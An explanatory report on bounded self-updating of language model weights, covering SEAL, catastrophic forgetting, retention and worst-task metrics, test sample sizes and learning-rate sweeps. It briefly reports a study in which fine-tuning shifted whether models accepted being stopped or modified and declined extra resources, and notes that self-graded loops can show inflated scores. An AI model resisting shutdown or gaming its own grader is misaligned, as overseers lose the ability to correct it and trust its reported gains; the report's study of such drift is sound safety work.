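# Bounded continual self-improvement in language models: when cautious updating beats aggressive updating

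## How a language model updates itself, and what restraint means

A language model is a program that takes some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and writes by picking tokens one after another. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. In continual self-improvement, a model produces or selects training material, uses it to update its own weights, is tested, and repeats the process with the resulting weights. The loop is "bounded" when the people who run it limit how much each round can change the model.

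Limits on updates matter because every skill depends on the same weights. An update that teaches a model some chemistry may also change how it does arithmetic or follows instructions. AI companies mostly avoid this problem. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in the AI publication Transformer, a frontier model's weights stay frozen once it is released, and a chatbot that seems to remember a user is reading notes from a separate database. Anyone who wants to keep updating the weights after release has to decide how much damage to old skills to accept in exchange for a new one.

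### Training, and what it can damage

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a small amount of new text. In supervised fine-tuning, the training text contains the desired output, and each step makes that output more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts of its own, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

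Both kinds of training move the weights in small steps. For each weight, the computer calculates the gradient, which is how steeply the error would rise if that weight increased. It then moves the weight in the direction opposite the gradient. In the simplest version, new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient, so a learning rate ten times larger makes the step ten times longer.

Many of the experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), because adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing resources. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed, trains two thin matrices A and B, and runs the model with W + BA. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix and a rank of 32, that means training 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Transformer compares the result to a sticky note in a cookbook. The comparison works as long as BA stays separate from W. In a repeated loop, experimenters often merge BA into W after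 each update, so the next update starts from changed weights.

An update's size can be measured by the change in the model's weights or in its behaviour. KL divergence measures the change in behaviour. If the old model gives token x the probability P(x) and the new one gives it Q(x), the divergence of Q from P is the sum over all tokens of Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x)). It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. If the old model split its probability evenly between two words and the new one puts 90% on the first, the divergence is about 0.53 bits (using base-2 logarithms; natural logarithms give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits). Swapping the two models in the formula gives about 0.74 bits, so a KL limit is ambiguous unless the order of the models is stated.

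Forgetting is the loss of earlier behaviour through training on something new. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), attributes the severe form, catastrophic forgetting, to interference, in which an update that helps the new task disturbs the internal representations that earlier tasks rely on. This creates a trade-off between plasticity (the capacity to learn) and stability (the capacity to keep what was learned). According to the survey, some of the forgetting that appears in test scores is spurious, because the model still has the knowledge but can no longer apply it to the task. Further training can restore that ability.

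Target gain is how much a round of training improves the skill it was meant to train. General-quality regression is how much the round worsens abilities it was not meant to change.

### One update cycle, in SEAL

An update cycle is one round of the loop: gather or generate data, train, test, then keep or discard the new weights. The best-known worked example is SEAL, short for Self-Adapting Language Models, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built at MIT. Their main experiment tried to get facts from short passages into the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. The passages came from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension set. One cycle went like this:

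1. The model received a passage and a prompt asking for a list of its implications. The list it wrote is the "self-edit".
2. The experimenters fine-tuned the model on the passage and the self-edit, using LoRA at rank 32, a learning rate of 0.001 and ten passes over the text.
3. They took the passage away and put about five questions on it to the updated model. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, compared the answers with SQuAD's reference answers.
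4. The score became the reward for having written that self-edit.

For each of 50 passages the model wrote five self-edits, and the experimenters trained and tested each one three times with different random seeds. These 750 trial updates took about six hours on two H100 processors. The experimenters then picked the best self-edit for each passage and fine-tuned the model to write self-edits like those 50.

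SEAL contains two different updates. The inner update puts a passage into the weights. The outer update trains the model to write better self-edits. It starts from the weights as they stood before the trials, so a trial update affects the lasting model only by helping to select training examples. The outer loop serves the purpose of reinforcement learning but works by supervised fine-tuning. Zweiger and colleagues tried two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, found training unstable, and instead trained the model to imitate the successful self-edits.

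Without the passage in view, the original model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised this to 33.5%. Adding implications written by the untrained model raised it to 39.7%, and using implications from GPT-4.1 instead raised it to 46.3%. Implications from the model after two outer rounds of training gave the highest accuracy, 47.0%. In each case, the model learned a single passage, answered questions about it, and was reset before the next one.

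### When the edits accumulate

Continual improvement requires updates to persist, so Zweiger and colleagues ran a separate test in which each passage in a stream triggered a new self-edit on top of the earlier ones. After each update, they asked the model the questions for every passage so far. Nothing in the set-up protected earlier learning, and they kept every edit regardless of its effect.

Scores on earlier passages fell gradually over the run's eight edits, though the model never collapsed completely. The standard errors are roughly two to four percentage points, so the evidence of forgetting is the overall downward trend rather than any small dip from one edit to the next. All the test questions concerned passages from the stream, so the test measured forgetting of recently taught facts but not regression in the model's general quality.

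Results were much worse over a longer stream of updates. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, applied SEAL's kind of update to 100 passages in a row, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before the next update. Right after each update, the model correctly answered an average of 13.70% of the questions on the passage it had just studied. At the end of the stream, it correctly answered 1.30% of the questions on earlier passages. The same model with no updates scored 28.17%, far higher than either result. The updated model did poorly even on the newest passage, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that drift compounds from one update to the next.

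Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002, a fifth of SEAL's value for single passages, so a lower rate alone did not keep the loop from failing. I would not plot the eight-edit and hundred-edit results on one curve, because Wang and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model and had a frozen SEAL-trained copy write all the training text in advance. Zweiger and colleagues also give no separate training settings for their sequential run.

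Wang and colleagues also tested their own remedy, in which the model selects which layers to train and loses reward for forgetting. At the end of the stream, accuracy on earlier passages was 20.46%, compared with 14.64% for the same method without the penalty. This is a real improvement on 1.30%, but still lower than the accuracy of the original model without any updates.

### Changing the weights, or changing what surrounds them

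Much of what is called self-improvement leaves the model's weights unchanged. An agent can instead rewrite its own instructions, store notes on past tasks, or build up a library of tools. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, call this layer around the model the harness. AlphaEvolve searches for better programs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine revises an agent's own code. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, point out that both systems improve the scaffolding around a fixed model.

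Freezing the weights does not prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues ran three harness-updating methods on a frozen Gemini 3.6 Flash. One of them, GEPA, rewrites a strategy section in the agent's instructions. After 50 tasks that required the agent to ask users for missing details, the agent had gained 15.5 percentage points on tasks of that kind. The next 50 tasks penalised needless questions, and by the end the agent had lost 13 of those 15.5 points because the new advice had overwritten the old.

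A bad instruction is easier to undo than a bad weight update, though. Deleting the instruction restores the earlier agent because the underlying model never changed, while undoing a merged weight update requires a saved copy of the old weights. The settings that matter also differ, since a prompt has no learning rate. From here on, this report covers loops that change weights.

### How much of the loop is "self"

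In SEAL's passage experiment, the model wrote the training text, and people supplied nearly everything else. They wrote the prompt, chose the learning rate and the number of passes, and fixed the update rule. The questions and reference answers came from SQuAD, and the grader was another company's model. In a smaller experiment on visual puzzles, a one-billion-weight Llama model chose its own learning rate and number of passes. Training raised the share of its choices that led to a correct answer from 20% to 72.5%. A human-tuned configuration solved all the puzzles, which the experimenters had selected as solvable.

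The human-written prompt can contribute more to self-improvement than the model does. When Zweiger and colleagues replaced "list the implications" with a request to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, the model's self-edits led to a score of 49.4% before any reinforcement learning, higher than two rounds of it had achieved with the original prompt. Reinforcement learning with the better prompt then raised the score to 55.6%. Cheong and colleagues let a newer model, Qwen3-8B, write its own templates for self-edits. The best result was 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the human-written rewriting template under the same conditions, and the model's templates soon became very similar to one another.

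*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuing human correction and in which each round builds on the last. The definition explicitly allows outside teachers, verifiers and reward models. This seems sensible, but it covers systems with very different risks. SQuAD's answers stay the same when the model's weights change. If the model being updated also grades itself, however, the grading standard can change with the weights, and a rising score may mean only that the grader has become more lenient. The source of the test therefore matters when interpreting a paper's claim of self-improvement.

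### Four restraints, and what they are supposed to buy

The simplest restraint is a lower learning rate, which shortens every step. It needs no extra data and no extra test.

Anchoring keeps the model close to a fixed reference, the anchor, which may be data, outputs or weights from before the update. In replay, the most familiar form, the trainer mixes examples of earlier behaviour, either saved from before or generated by the model, into the new training data. Other forms penalise changes to the model's outputs or important weights.

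A per-cycle bound limits the total change to the model in each cycle, for instance by capping the KL divergence from the previous model or restricting which layers may train. LoRA is a loose bound of this kind because its low rank restricts the shape of the weight change BA but not its size.

Rollback means returning to an earlier saved set of weights after an update fails. It depends on a gate, a test that the updated model must pass before it replaces the current one. SEAL has no such gate for a stream of edits. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) tries to fix this.

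"Conservative" and "aggressive" are shorthand for where a loop stands on these settings:

| Setting | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | Low learning rate, few passes over the data | High learning rate, many passes |
| Anchor | Replay, or a penalty for moving away from the old model | New data only |
| Change per cycle | A stated cap on KL divergence or weight movement | No cap |
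| Acceptance | A gate, with saved weights to return to | Every update stays |

A loop can be conservative in some respects and aggressive in others. The hundred-passage run, for example, used a moderate learning rate but no anchor, cap or gate.

The labels describe only the settings, not the results. Wang and colleagues varied the outer loop that trains their layer-choosing model, and called one setting aggressive. At a learning rate of 0.0003, it reached 41.00% on newly taught passages and 27.30% on their retention score, while a run at 0.00005 reached 35.90% and 74.20%. The aggressive run therefore scored about five points higher on new passages but about 47 points lower on retention. (The runs also differed in how many examples went into each step, and this retention score uses a different formula from the one behind the 1.30%.) Another run at 0.0003, with other settings changed, reached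 only 12.90% on new passages, so aggressive updating does not reliably improve learning.

Cautious updating does not reliably help either. With a learning rate of zero, a model has perfect retention (the share of answers correct before an update that are still correct after it) but no target gain. An update too small to teach anything has nearly the same result and uses computing time. When Zweiger and colleagues tuned SEAL's learning rate for single passages, they tried values from 0.0001 to 0.002 and chose 0.001 over three lower ones, which suggests that the gentler updates taught the model less. They tuned for what the model learned from one passage and did not take forgetting into account.

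Whether conservative updating works better has to be tested by measuring both gains and losses over many cycles, since some loops improve for a while before they collapse. Anyone running a loop needs to find its operating envelope, the range of settings within which repeated cycles bring gains and keep general-quality regression below a stated limit. For some combinations of model and task, that range may be narrow or lie at higher learning rates than a cautious person would pick.

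## Measuring gains and damage before the first update

Judging an update means comparing the new model with the old one, which requires test results for the old one on the relevant skills. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on Python competition problems and tested them on both Python and C++. After three cycles, models trained with plain reinforcement learning solved 45.6% of the Python problems and 17.8% of the C++ ones. Models trained under an early version of Lin's controller, which was meant to prevent regressions, solved 32.1% and 24.3%. The models that were better at Python were apparently worse at C++, although the C++ ranges overlap across three runs each. The comparison includes no C++ score from before training, so it can't show whether either method damaged that skill.

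### Ability as a list of scores

Lin represents a model's ability as a vector c = (c₁, …, c_K) of K test scores between 0 and 1. An update adds some change δ to each score, up or down. Before training, the operator picks one score as the target, marts others as protected and sets a tolerance ε. A hidden regression happens when the target score rises while at least one protected score falls by more than ε. With a tolerance of one point, an update that raises the target Python score by six points and lowers a protected instruction-following score by three is a hidden regression, but it would not be if the protected score fell by only half a point.

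Lin concedes that damage to an ability outside the list goes unnoticed. A test can also reveal damage only if the model's starting score is high enough to fall. Lin's models solved about 0% of problems in languages other than English, so no update could have made that score worse. In one study from *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) calculated forgetting only for tests on which the original model had at least 200 right answers.

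The list should cover behaviour as well as skill. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on subtly harmful medical advice. A preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score did not move, so on its own it would have hidden changes in two of them: whether the model turned down extra resources for itself, and whether it accepted being stopped or modified.

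### How small losses add up

Suppose a loop keeps every update that raises the target score, and each such update costs protected skill j an average of μⱼ. Lin's drift formula gives the expected change after T cycles:

expected change in cⱼ = −μⱼ × T

An average loss of 0.3 points per cycle is well within a one-point tolerance, but it adds up to 6 points after 20 cycles. The variance of the total loss also grows in proportion to the number of cycles. If the loss in a single cycle has a standard deviation of one point, the total after 20 cycles has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so some runs would lose more than ten points and others almost nothing.

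The formula assumes that the average loss stays the same from cycle to cycle, and the variance calculation also assumes that each cycle's loss is independent of the others. Both assumptions are doubtful. Lin's definitions let an update's effect depend on the model's current scores, and Lin's runs often lost most of a gain in a single training step. I would use the formula to set a limit on the loss per cycle rather than to forecast the total. An operator who can accept losing six points over 20 cycles can allow a loss of 0.3 points per cycle. This limit only works if the operator compares each new model with the original as well as with its immediate predecessor.

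### When losses and gains cancel out

Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions. Before and after, they gave it 512 questions from each of four unrelated tests: ARC-Challenge (school science), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). Across the four tests, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right, so average accuracy rose by only 0.05 points.

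Retention measures losses separately from gains. If the original model got R answers right and the updated model gets L of those wrong, retention is 1 − L/R. The change in accuracy is (G − L)/N, where G is the number of newly right answers and N is the number of questions. The two accuracy scores alone are not enough to calculate retention, because gains offset losses in the change between them. For this update, retention averaged 94.3% over the three tests with enough right answers to count, so the model lost, on average, about one in 17 of the answers it had originally got right.

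Gains and losses can also cancel across tests. Worst-task change is the most negative change on any test in a group, and here it was −1.56 points, while the medical score rose by 1.17. With several training runs, there are two ways to calculate it. Suppose one run lowers the score on test A by three points and leaves test B unchanged, and a second run lowers B by three and leaves A unchanged. Averaging the runs first gives a worst change of −1.5, whereas taking the worst test in each run and then averaging gives −3. Cho and colleagues use each method in different studies, so readers have to check which one a figure refers to.

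A model can lose right answers without losing knowledge. In another of their runs, a 1.7-billion-weight model fell from 64.65% to 61.72% on PIQA and kept only 45.6% of its earlier right answers. Those figures imply that 180 right answers became wrong and 165 wrong answers became right, which is 91% of the answers it had previously got wrong. Training on medicine is unlikely to have taught it that much physical reasoning. PIQA has two options per question, so a change in which option the model tends to favour would produce this pattern.

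### What each measure detects

Perplexity and KL divergence don't need an answer key, so they are easier to measure on large amounts of text than accuracy and retention, which do.

| Measure | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Net gain or loss on a test | Losses that new right answers offset |
| Retention | Loss of individual right answers | Newly right answers, and the reason for a loss |
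| Worst-task change | Damage concentrated in one test | Damage outside the chosen tests |
| Perplexity on general text | Broad damage to next-token prediction | Failures in text the model writes itself |
| KL divergence from the starting model | Shifts in output probabilities on the chosen prompts | Whether a shift helps or harms |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts existing text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives each actual next token. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Perplexity can be precise because every token contributes a measurement, but the model always predicts from the existing text and never has to continue from its own mistakes. Cho and colleagues warn that a lower loss on reference answers does not show that the model can still generate good answers.

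In their 1.7-billion-weight run, the SVAMP score fell from 78.3% to 19.5%, while the number of responses in which the grading script could find no valid final number rose from 92 to 303 out of 512. Some of the apparent loss of arithmetic ability may therefore be a change in how the model presents its answers. That change still harms a user who needs a usable number, but it may require a different remedy from a loss of arithmetic ability.

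Averaging KL divergence over tokens can hide an important change. If one token in a 200-token answer contributes two nats and the others contribute nothing, the average is 0.01 nats per token, even if that token is the final digit of a sum. The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether the model got better or worse. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compared compressed versions of an eight-billion-weight Llama model with the original. One version changed 8.71% of the right-or-wrong scores with no loss of accuracy, while another changed 9.03% and lost 0.79 points. They counted changed scores rather than measuring KL divergence, but both measures have this limitation.

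A jump in perplexity or KL divergence is a good reason to look more closely at an update, but accuracy and retention on each test should determine whether the update did damage.

### Keeping protection apart from judgement

Cho and colleagues divided their tests by role. Two tests supplied the new skills. Four more (MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and BoolQ) were available for replay, with separate questions for rehearsal and testing. The remaining four, on which the gains and losses cancelled, were held out. Nothing about them, including their descriptions and scores, could influence what the model rehearsed.

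The separation matters because rehearsal can improve the rehearsed test without protecting much else. When Cho and colleagues replaced some of the medical questions with examples from one randomly chosen replay test, the largest drop on the replay tests shrank from 3.04 to 1.37 points, while the largest drop on the held-out tests went from 1.56 to 1.76. The held-out difference is too small to be meaningful with two runs, and held-out retention rose slightly, to 95.0%. Still, looking only at the replay tests would have overestimated the protection.

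A held-out test becomes less reliable when it is used repeatedly to decide which updates to keep. If an operator discards every update that hurts WinoGrande over thirty cycles, part of the final model's WinoGrande score comes from that selection. The operator therefore needs another set of tests that they rarely check and never use to accept updates. Kaplan took a similar precaution by writing new questions for the two kinds of behaviour that the preliminary run had pointed to, and reporting results only from those questions.

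The held-out tests should also cover different skills, since the training topic and the learning rate both affect which skills suffer. It helps if at least one test has the model write out its answer. Cho and colleagues scored their multiple-choice tests by comparing the model's loss on each option, and that method would not have exposed the missing numbers on SVAMP.

### How small a loss the test can reveal

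When both models answer the same questions, only the answers that change between right and wrong affect the difference in accuracy. Kübler and colleagues show that, if the update has no real effect on accuracy, the variance of the measured difference is p/N, where p is the share of answers that change and N is the number of questions. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, p was 3.56% + 3.61% = 7.17%. With 512 questions:

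standard error = √(0.0717 / 512) = 0.0118, or about 1.2 percentage points

A one-point loss is smaller than one standard error. About 37 answers would change, and with a one-point loss, roughly 21 of them would go from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. A fair coin tossed 37 times gives 21 or more heads about a quarter of the time. Kübler and colleagues' test counts the losses among the changed answers and calculates how often a fair coin would give at least that many heads. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would detect a real one-point loss only about one time in five.

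The right number of questions follows from a formula that Miller (2024) gives in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, it reduces to n = 7.85 × p/δ², where δ is the loss to detect. At the same 7.17% rate of change:

| Real loss | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 3 points | about 630 |
| 2 points | about 1,400 |
| 1 point | about 5,600 |
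| 0.5 points | about 22,500 |

A gate with a one-point tolerance and 512 questions would therefore react mostly to chance. Pooling the four held-out tests gives 2,048 questions and a standard error of about 0.6 points. Treated as a single run, the +0.05 result then has a 95% range from about −1.1 to +1.2, which does not rule out an average loss of one point. Kaplan recommends that whenever a test finds no change, the report should state how large a change the test could have missed. I think a claim of "no regression" means little without that figure.

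These numbers depend on comparing the models question by question. If the analyst instead treats the two scores as independent, and the original model gets two-thirds of the answers right, the standard error with 512 questions rises from 1.2 to about 2.9 points.

These estimates also assume that the questions are unrelated. SEAL's tests had about five questions per passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of them wrong. For one reading test, DROP, Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Offsetting a threefold increase in standard error takes roughly nine times as many questions.

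Running the same test again addresses only one of two kinds of noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the particular questions chosen. Repeated runs on 512 fixed questions show only prediction noise, so a score can look steady and still be a poor measure of the underlying skill. Averaging several answers per question does reduce prediction noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that a paired comparison needs a difference of about eight points to be significant, or two to four points with averaging.

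Worst-task change is especially easy to misread because the lowest of several results is likely to be low partly by chance. If an update did no real damage and each of four tests had a standard error of 1.2 points, the worst result would average about −1.2. The −1.56 in the medical experiment is not far from that. To account for this, Kübler and colleagues simulate many sets of tests in which each changed answer is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, then check how often the worst simulated result is as bad as the real one.

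They also suggest saving money by dropping questions whose scores are unlikely to change. They ran the original Llama model ten times with some randomness on a test of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining questions included 86% to 89% of the answers that changed in two compressed models. I would be more careful about dropping questions in a self-improvement loop, because training on new material can make a model fail questions it used to get right reliably, and the test is meant to detect such losses.

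### What to save before training

The baseline record needs to include the starting weights and the starting model's answer to every test question. Retention and the paired standard error both depend on those individual answers. The record also needs the prompts, the grader, the answer-extraction script and the sampling settings, because a change in any of them between tests can look like a change in the model.

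Hardware and software belong on the list too. Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model with the same command and found that 1.31% of its scores changed. Switching the software or the processors raised this to as much as 2.8%, with no significant loss of accuracy.

The operator should test the starting model twice before training, which Kaplan calls a null test. The difference between the two runs shows how much apparent damage comes from noise alone. This test is essential for measuring retention when the model samples its answers at random. Suppose the model's chance of getting a question right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the test, an assumption Miller uses in a worked example. An unchanged model would repeat only two-thirds of its right answers on the second run. A retention score of 67% after an update would therefore be normal for this model, though it would be alarming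 for one with stable answers.

For models that can reason before they answer, Kaplan's results support running all the tests both with and without reasoning. With reasoning on, a Qwen3.5-9B model whose medical training data was three-quarters harmful behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, behaviour from the same weights worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. An operator who recorded a baseline in only one mode would have nothing to compare later results against in the other.

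## Choosing the learning rate

Once the baseline is saved, the operator needs a learning rate for the first update. Whether a rate is high or low depends on the kind of training. SEAL's rate of 0.001 was for LoRA's small added matrices, which usually take much higher learning rates than the model's original weights. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tried rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001 for most methods and from 0.0002 to 0.2 for LoRA. Most of the experiments below train all the weights, so their rates are small and easier to read in scientific notation, where 1e-5 means 0.00001.

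A lower learning rate usually does less damage, partly just because the model learns less of the new material and so changes less. The stronger argument for a low rate is that it does less damage for the same amount of learning.

### Equal training loss, unequal damage

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tested this on four open models with about a billion weights each: OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3. They fine-tuned each at a range of learning rates on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant, and compared the runs at equal training loss. Training loss is the average negative log probability the model gives to the tokens it is learning to produce, so runs with equal loss fit the new material equally well. To measure damage, they averaged the model's accuracy on six tests of general knowledge and reasoning, including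 ARC, PIQA and HellaSwag.

Every model lost some general ability, and at any given training loss, the runs with higher learning rates had lost more. Every run raised the rate from near zero over 20 warm-up steps and then held it constant, so the schedule could not explain the difference. On a second dataset, Tülu 3, the models forgot the most early in training and then held steady. Rofin and colleagues did not compare runs that performed equally well on new examples, so their experiment can't show which rate leads to the best learning.

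They also measured how far the models' internal features had moved. At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, and across many tokens these lists vary mostly along a limited set of directions. Rofin and colleagues found the k main directions in the original model and in the updated one, then calculated the mean principal angle between the two sets:

mean principal angle = (1/k) × the sum of arccos(σᵢ)

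Each σᵢ is the cosine of one of the angles between the two sets. The result is zero if the model still uses the same directions and grows as they rotate away. At equal training loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles. In Gemma 3, the angle agreed almost perfectly with a separate measure of feature change based on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into more interpretable parts.

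To find out why, Rofin and colleagues tested the model at points partway along each of the first 100 updates. The loss was convex in the step size, falling steeply at the start of a step and then levelling off, while the angle grew roughly linearly. The last stretch of a long step therefore moved the features about as much as the first stretch but reduced the loss by less.

### One long step and seven short ones

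A model with a single weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the weight is at distance w from its best value and the loss is ½hw². The number h is the curvature, or how quickly the slope steepens as the weight moves away from the best value. The gradient is hw, so a step at learning rate η moves the weight by ηhw and reduces the loss by η(hw)²(1 − ηh/2). If drift is proportional to the distance moved, then

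drift per unit of loss removed ∝ 1/(hw) × 1/(1 − ηh/2)

Consider a gradient step with learning rate η on a quadratic loss with curvature h. For a gradient of a given size, the distance the weight moves per unit of loss removed is proportional to 1/(1 − ηh/2). With h = 10, this factor is 1.05 at η = 0.01 and 4 at η = 0.15. At η = 0.2, the step takes the weight to a point with the same loss on the other side of the minimum, so it removes no loss.

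Suppose the weight starts at w = 1, where the loss is 5. One step at η = 0.15 moves it by 1.5, past the minimum to −0.5, and cuts the loss to 1.25. At η = 0.01, about seven steps bring the weight to +0.5, which also cuts the loss to about 1.25 but moves the weight only a third as far.

Cutting the rate to 0.001 raises the number of steps to about 69, but the weight still moves 0.5. In this example, a low rate helps only by preventing overshooting, which does not occur below η = 0.1.

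A real model's loss curves steeply in some directions and very little in others, so a single learning rate can overshoot in the steep directions while making slow progress in the shallow ones. Most of these experiments also use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so the formula above doesn't carry over exactly. Rofin and colleagues trained with AdamW, though, and still found the convex loss and the nearly straight line of drift.

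### Why a longer-trained model can be more fragile

Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. In the one-weight example, doubling h changes 1/(1 − ηh/2) as much as doubling η does. At η = 0.09, raising h from 10 to 20 increases the expression from 1.8 to 10. A learning rate that suits one model can therefore be far too high for a sharper one.

In ordinary gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate and steps stop being stable. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which raises this limit and lets the model become sharper. Rofin and colleagues argue that this explains catastrophic overtraining, in which a model that has had more pretraining ends up worse after fine-tuning than an earlier version of itself.

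Calculating sharpness directly takes too much computation for a large model. Rofin and colleagues instead made tiny random changes to the weights and measured the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's. By this measure, models became sharper during pretraining. The clearest example was SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights. Its developers held the learning rate steady for most of pretraining and then cut it. Sharpness stayed flat until the cut and then rose steeply, as did the forgetting caused by a fixed amount of fine-tuning.

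A direct test of cause and effect did not support this. Rofin and colleagues resumed SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness followed similar curves in both runs and, if anything, declined slightly. They suspect that the runs were too short or that their substitute training data distorted them, and they don't claim to have shown causation.

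Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) give some independent support in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They found that pretraining models of one and eight billion parameters at a constant learning rate left them in flatter regions of the loss, where they adapted better to fine-tuning. They measured performance after fine-tuning, which is related to forgetting but isn't a measure of it.

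Limited capacity is another possible explanation. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with six million weights on English for different lengths of time, then taught them Spanish. The longer-trained models had forgotten more English by the time they reached the same Spanish loss, which the researchers attribute to a lack of room for new information. Sharpness and lack of room could both contribute. In either case, the old learning rate may no longer be safe when an operator replaces the base model with a longer-trained version.

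### Five rates on one model

In October 2026, Cho and colleagues reported a learning-rate sweep that measured both target gain and retention. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on C-STANCE, a task of classifying a Chinese text's stance into one of three categories, using 1,024 examples and 64 updates. They trained with two random seeds at each of five learning rates and used the same four held-out tests as in the medical experiment.

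| Learning rate | Gain on C-STANCE (points) | Average held-out change (points) | Worst held-out change (points) | Held-out retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-7 | +12.01 ± 0.10 | −0.10 ± 0.10 | −0.49 ± 0.10 | 97.02% ± 0.05 |
| 3e-7 | +3.32 ± 5.08 | −0.73 ± 0.34 | −2.15 ± 0.39 | 94.65% ± 0.87 |
| 1e-6 | +10.45 ± 1.86 | −1.98 ± 0.46 | −9.57 ± 0.59 | 89.60% ± 0.38 |
| 3e-6 | +9.67 ± 0.49 | −3.03 ± 0.24 | −19.63 ± 0.88 | 82.22% ± 0.25 |
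| 1e-5 | −2.05 ± 0.88 | −28.00 ± 3.00 | −63.18 ± 6.35 | 32.88% ± 4.56 |

On average, the lowest rate produced the largest target gain and the least forgetting. Raising the rate thirtyfold, from 1e-7 to 3e-6, reduced target gain by 2.3 points and retention by nearly 15 points. At 1e-5, the model got worse at the new task and kept only a third of its earlier right answers. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

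The 3e-7 row doesn't fit the pattern. With two seeds, the standard error is half the gap between their results, so one run gained about 8.4 points and the other lost about 1.8. The results at neighbouring rates don't explain the loss, and two runs are too few to tell whether it was a fluke.

The same calculation gives gains of about 11.9 and 12.1 points for the runs at 1e-7, and about 8.6 and 12.3 points for those at 1e-6. The largest gain came from a run at 1e-6, so the sweep is weak evidence that the model learns more at 1e-7. The evidence on retention is much stronger, because the differences in retention between rates are many times larger than the standard errors.

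At a learning rate of 3e-6, the average held-out score fell by only 3.03 points, but the score on the worst held-out test fell by nearly 20. An operator who looked only at the C-STANCE score and the held-out average might reasonably have accepted that update.

### When 1e-5 works and when it fails

Cho and colleagues also ran a broader sweep of 36 runs. It covered three models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and the newer Qwen3.5-4B), two new tasks (C-STANCE and the medical exam questions), three learning rates and two seeds. Each run made one pass over 256 examples, in 16 updates. At 1e-5, the new-task score fell for all six combinations of model and task.

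At a learning rate of 1e-6, Qwen3.5-4B gained 4.7 points on the medical questions and 7.8 on C-STANCE. As a side effect, its score on SVAMP's arithmetic problems also rose, by about six points after the medical training but only about one after C-STANCE. Cho and colleagues warn that the sweep does not establish a learning rate that is safe for every model.

Yet they used 1e-5 successfully in the same paper's main experiments. In those runs, Qwen3-4B's C-STANCE score rose from 52.44% to 80.21%, averaged over five seeds, while scores on the held-out tests fell by an average of 4.34 points. This gain is far larger than any in the sweeps, so ruling out 1e-5 based on the sweeps would have meant giving up a very useful update.

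The number of training examples does not explain the difference, since Qwen3-1.7B also failed at 1e-5 with 1,024 examples of C-STANCE. Model size does not explain it either, since Qwen3-1.7B's results varied even when it trained at 1e-5 on 1,024 medical questions each time. In the main experiments, its held-out scores fell by an average of 4.38 points. In the pilot run where its SVAMP score collapsed, they fell by an average of 17.92 points and its medical score fell by 4.49, even though 256 replay examples had been added for protection.

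In their appendices, Cho and colleagues describe the successful runs as a separate protocol, in which they chose 1e-5 during tuning and then fixed it for the evaluation. That explains why they used the rate, but not why it worked. For the failing 36-run sweep, they list full-parameter AdamW, 16 examples per update, a limit on gradient size, and a warm-up over the first 5% of updates where the number of updates allows it. Five percent of 16 updates is less than one, so those runs may have started at the full rate. They don't give an equivalent list for the successful runs.

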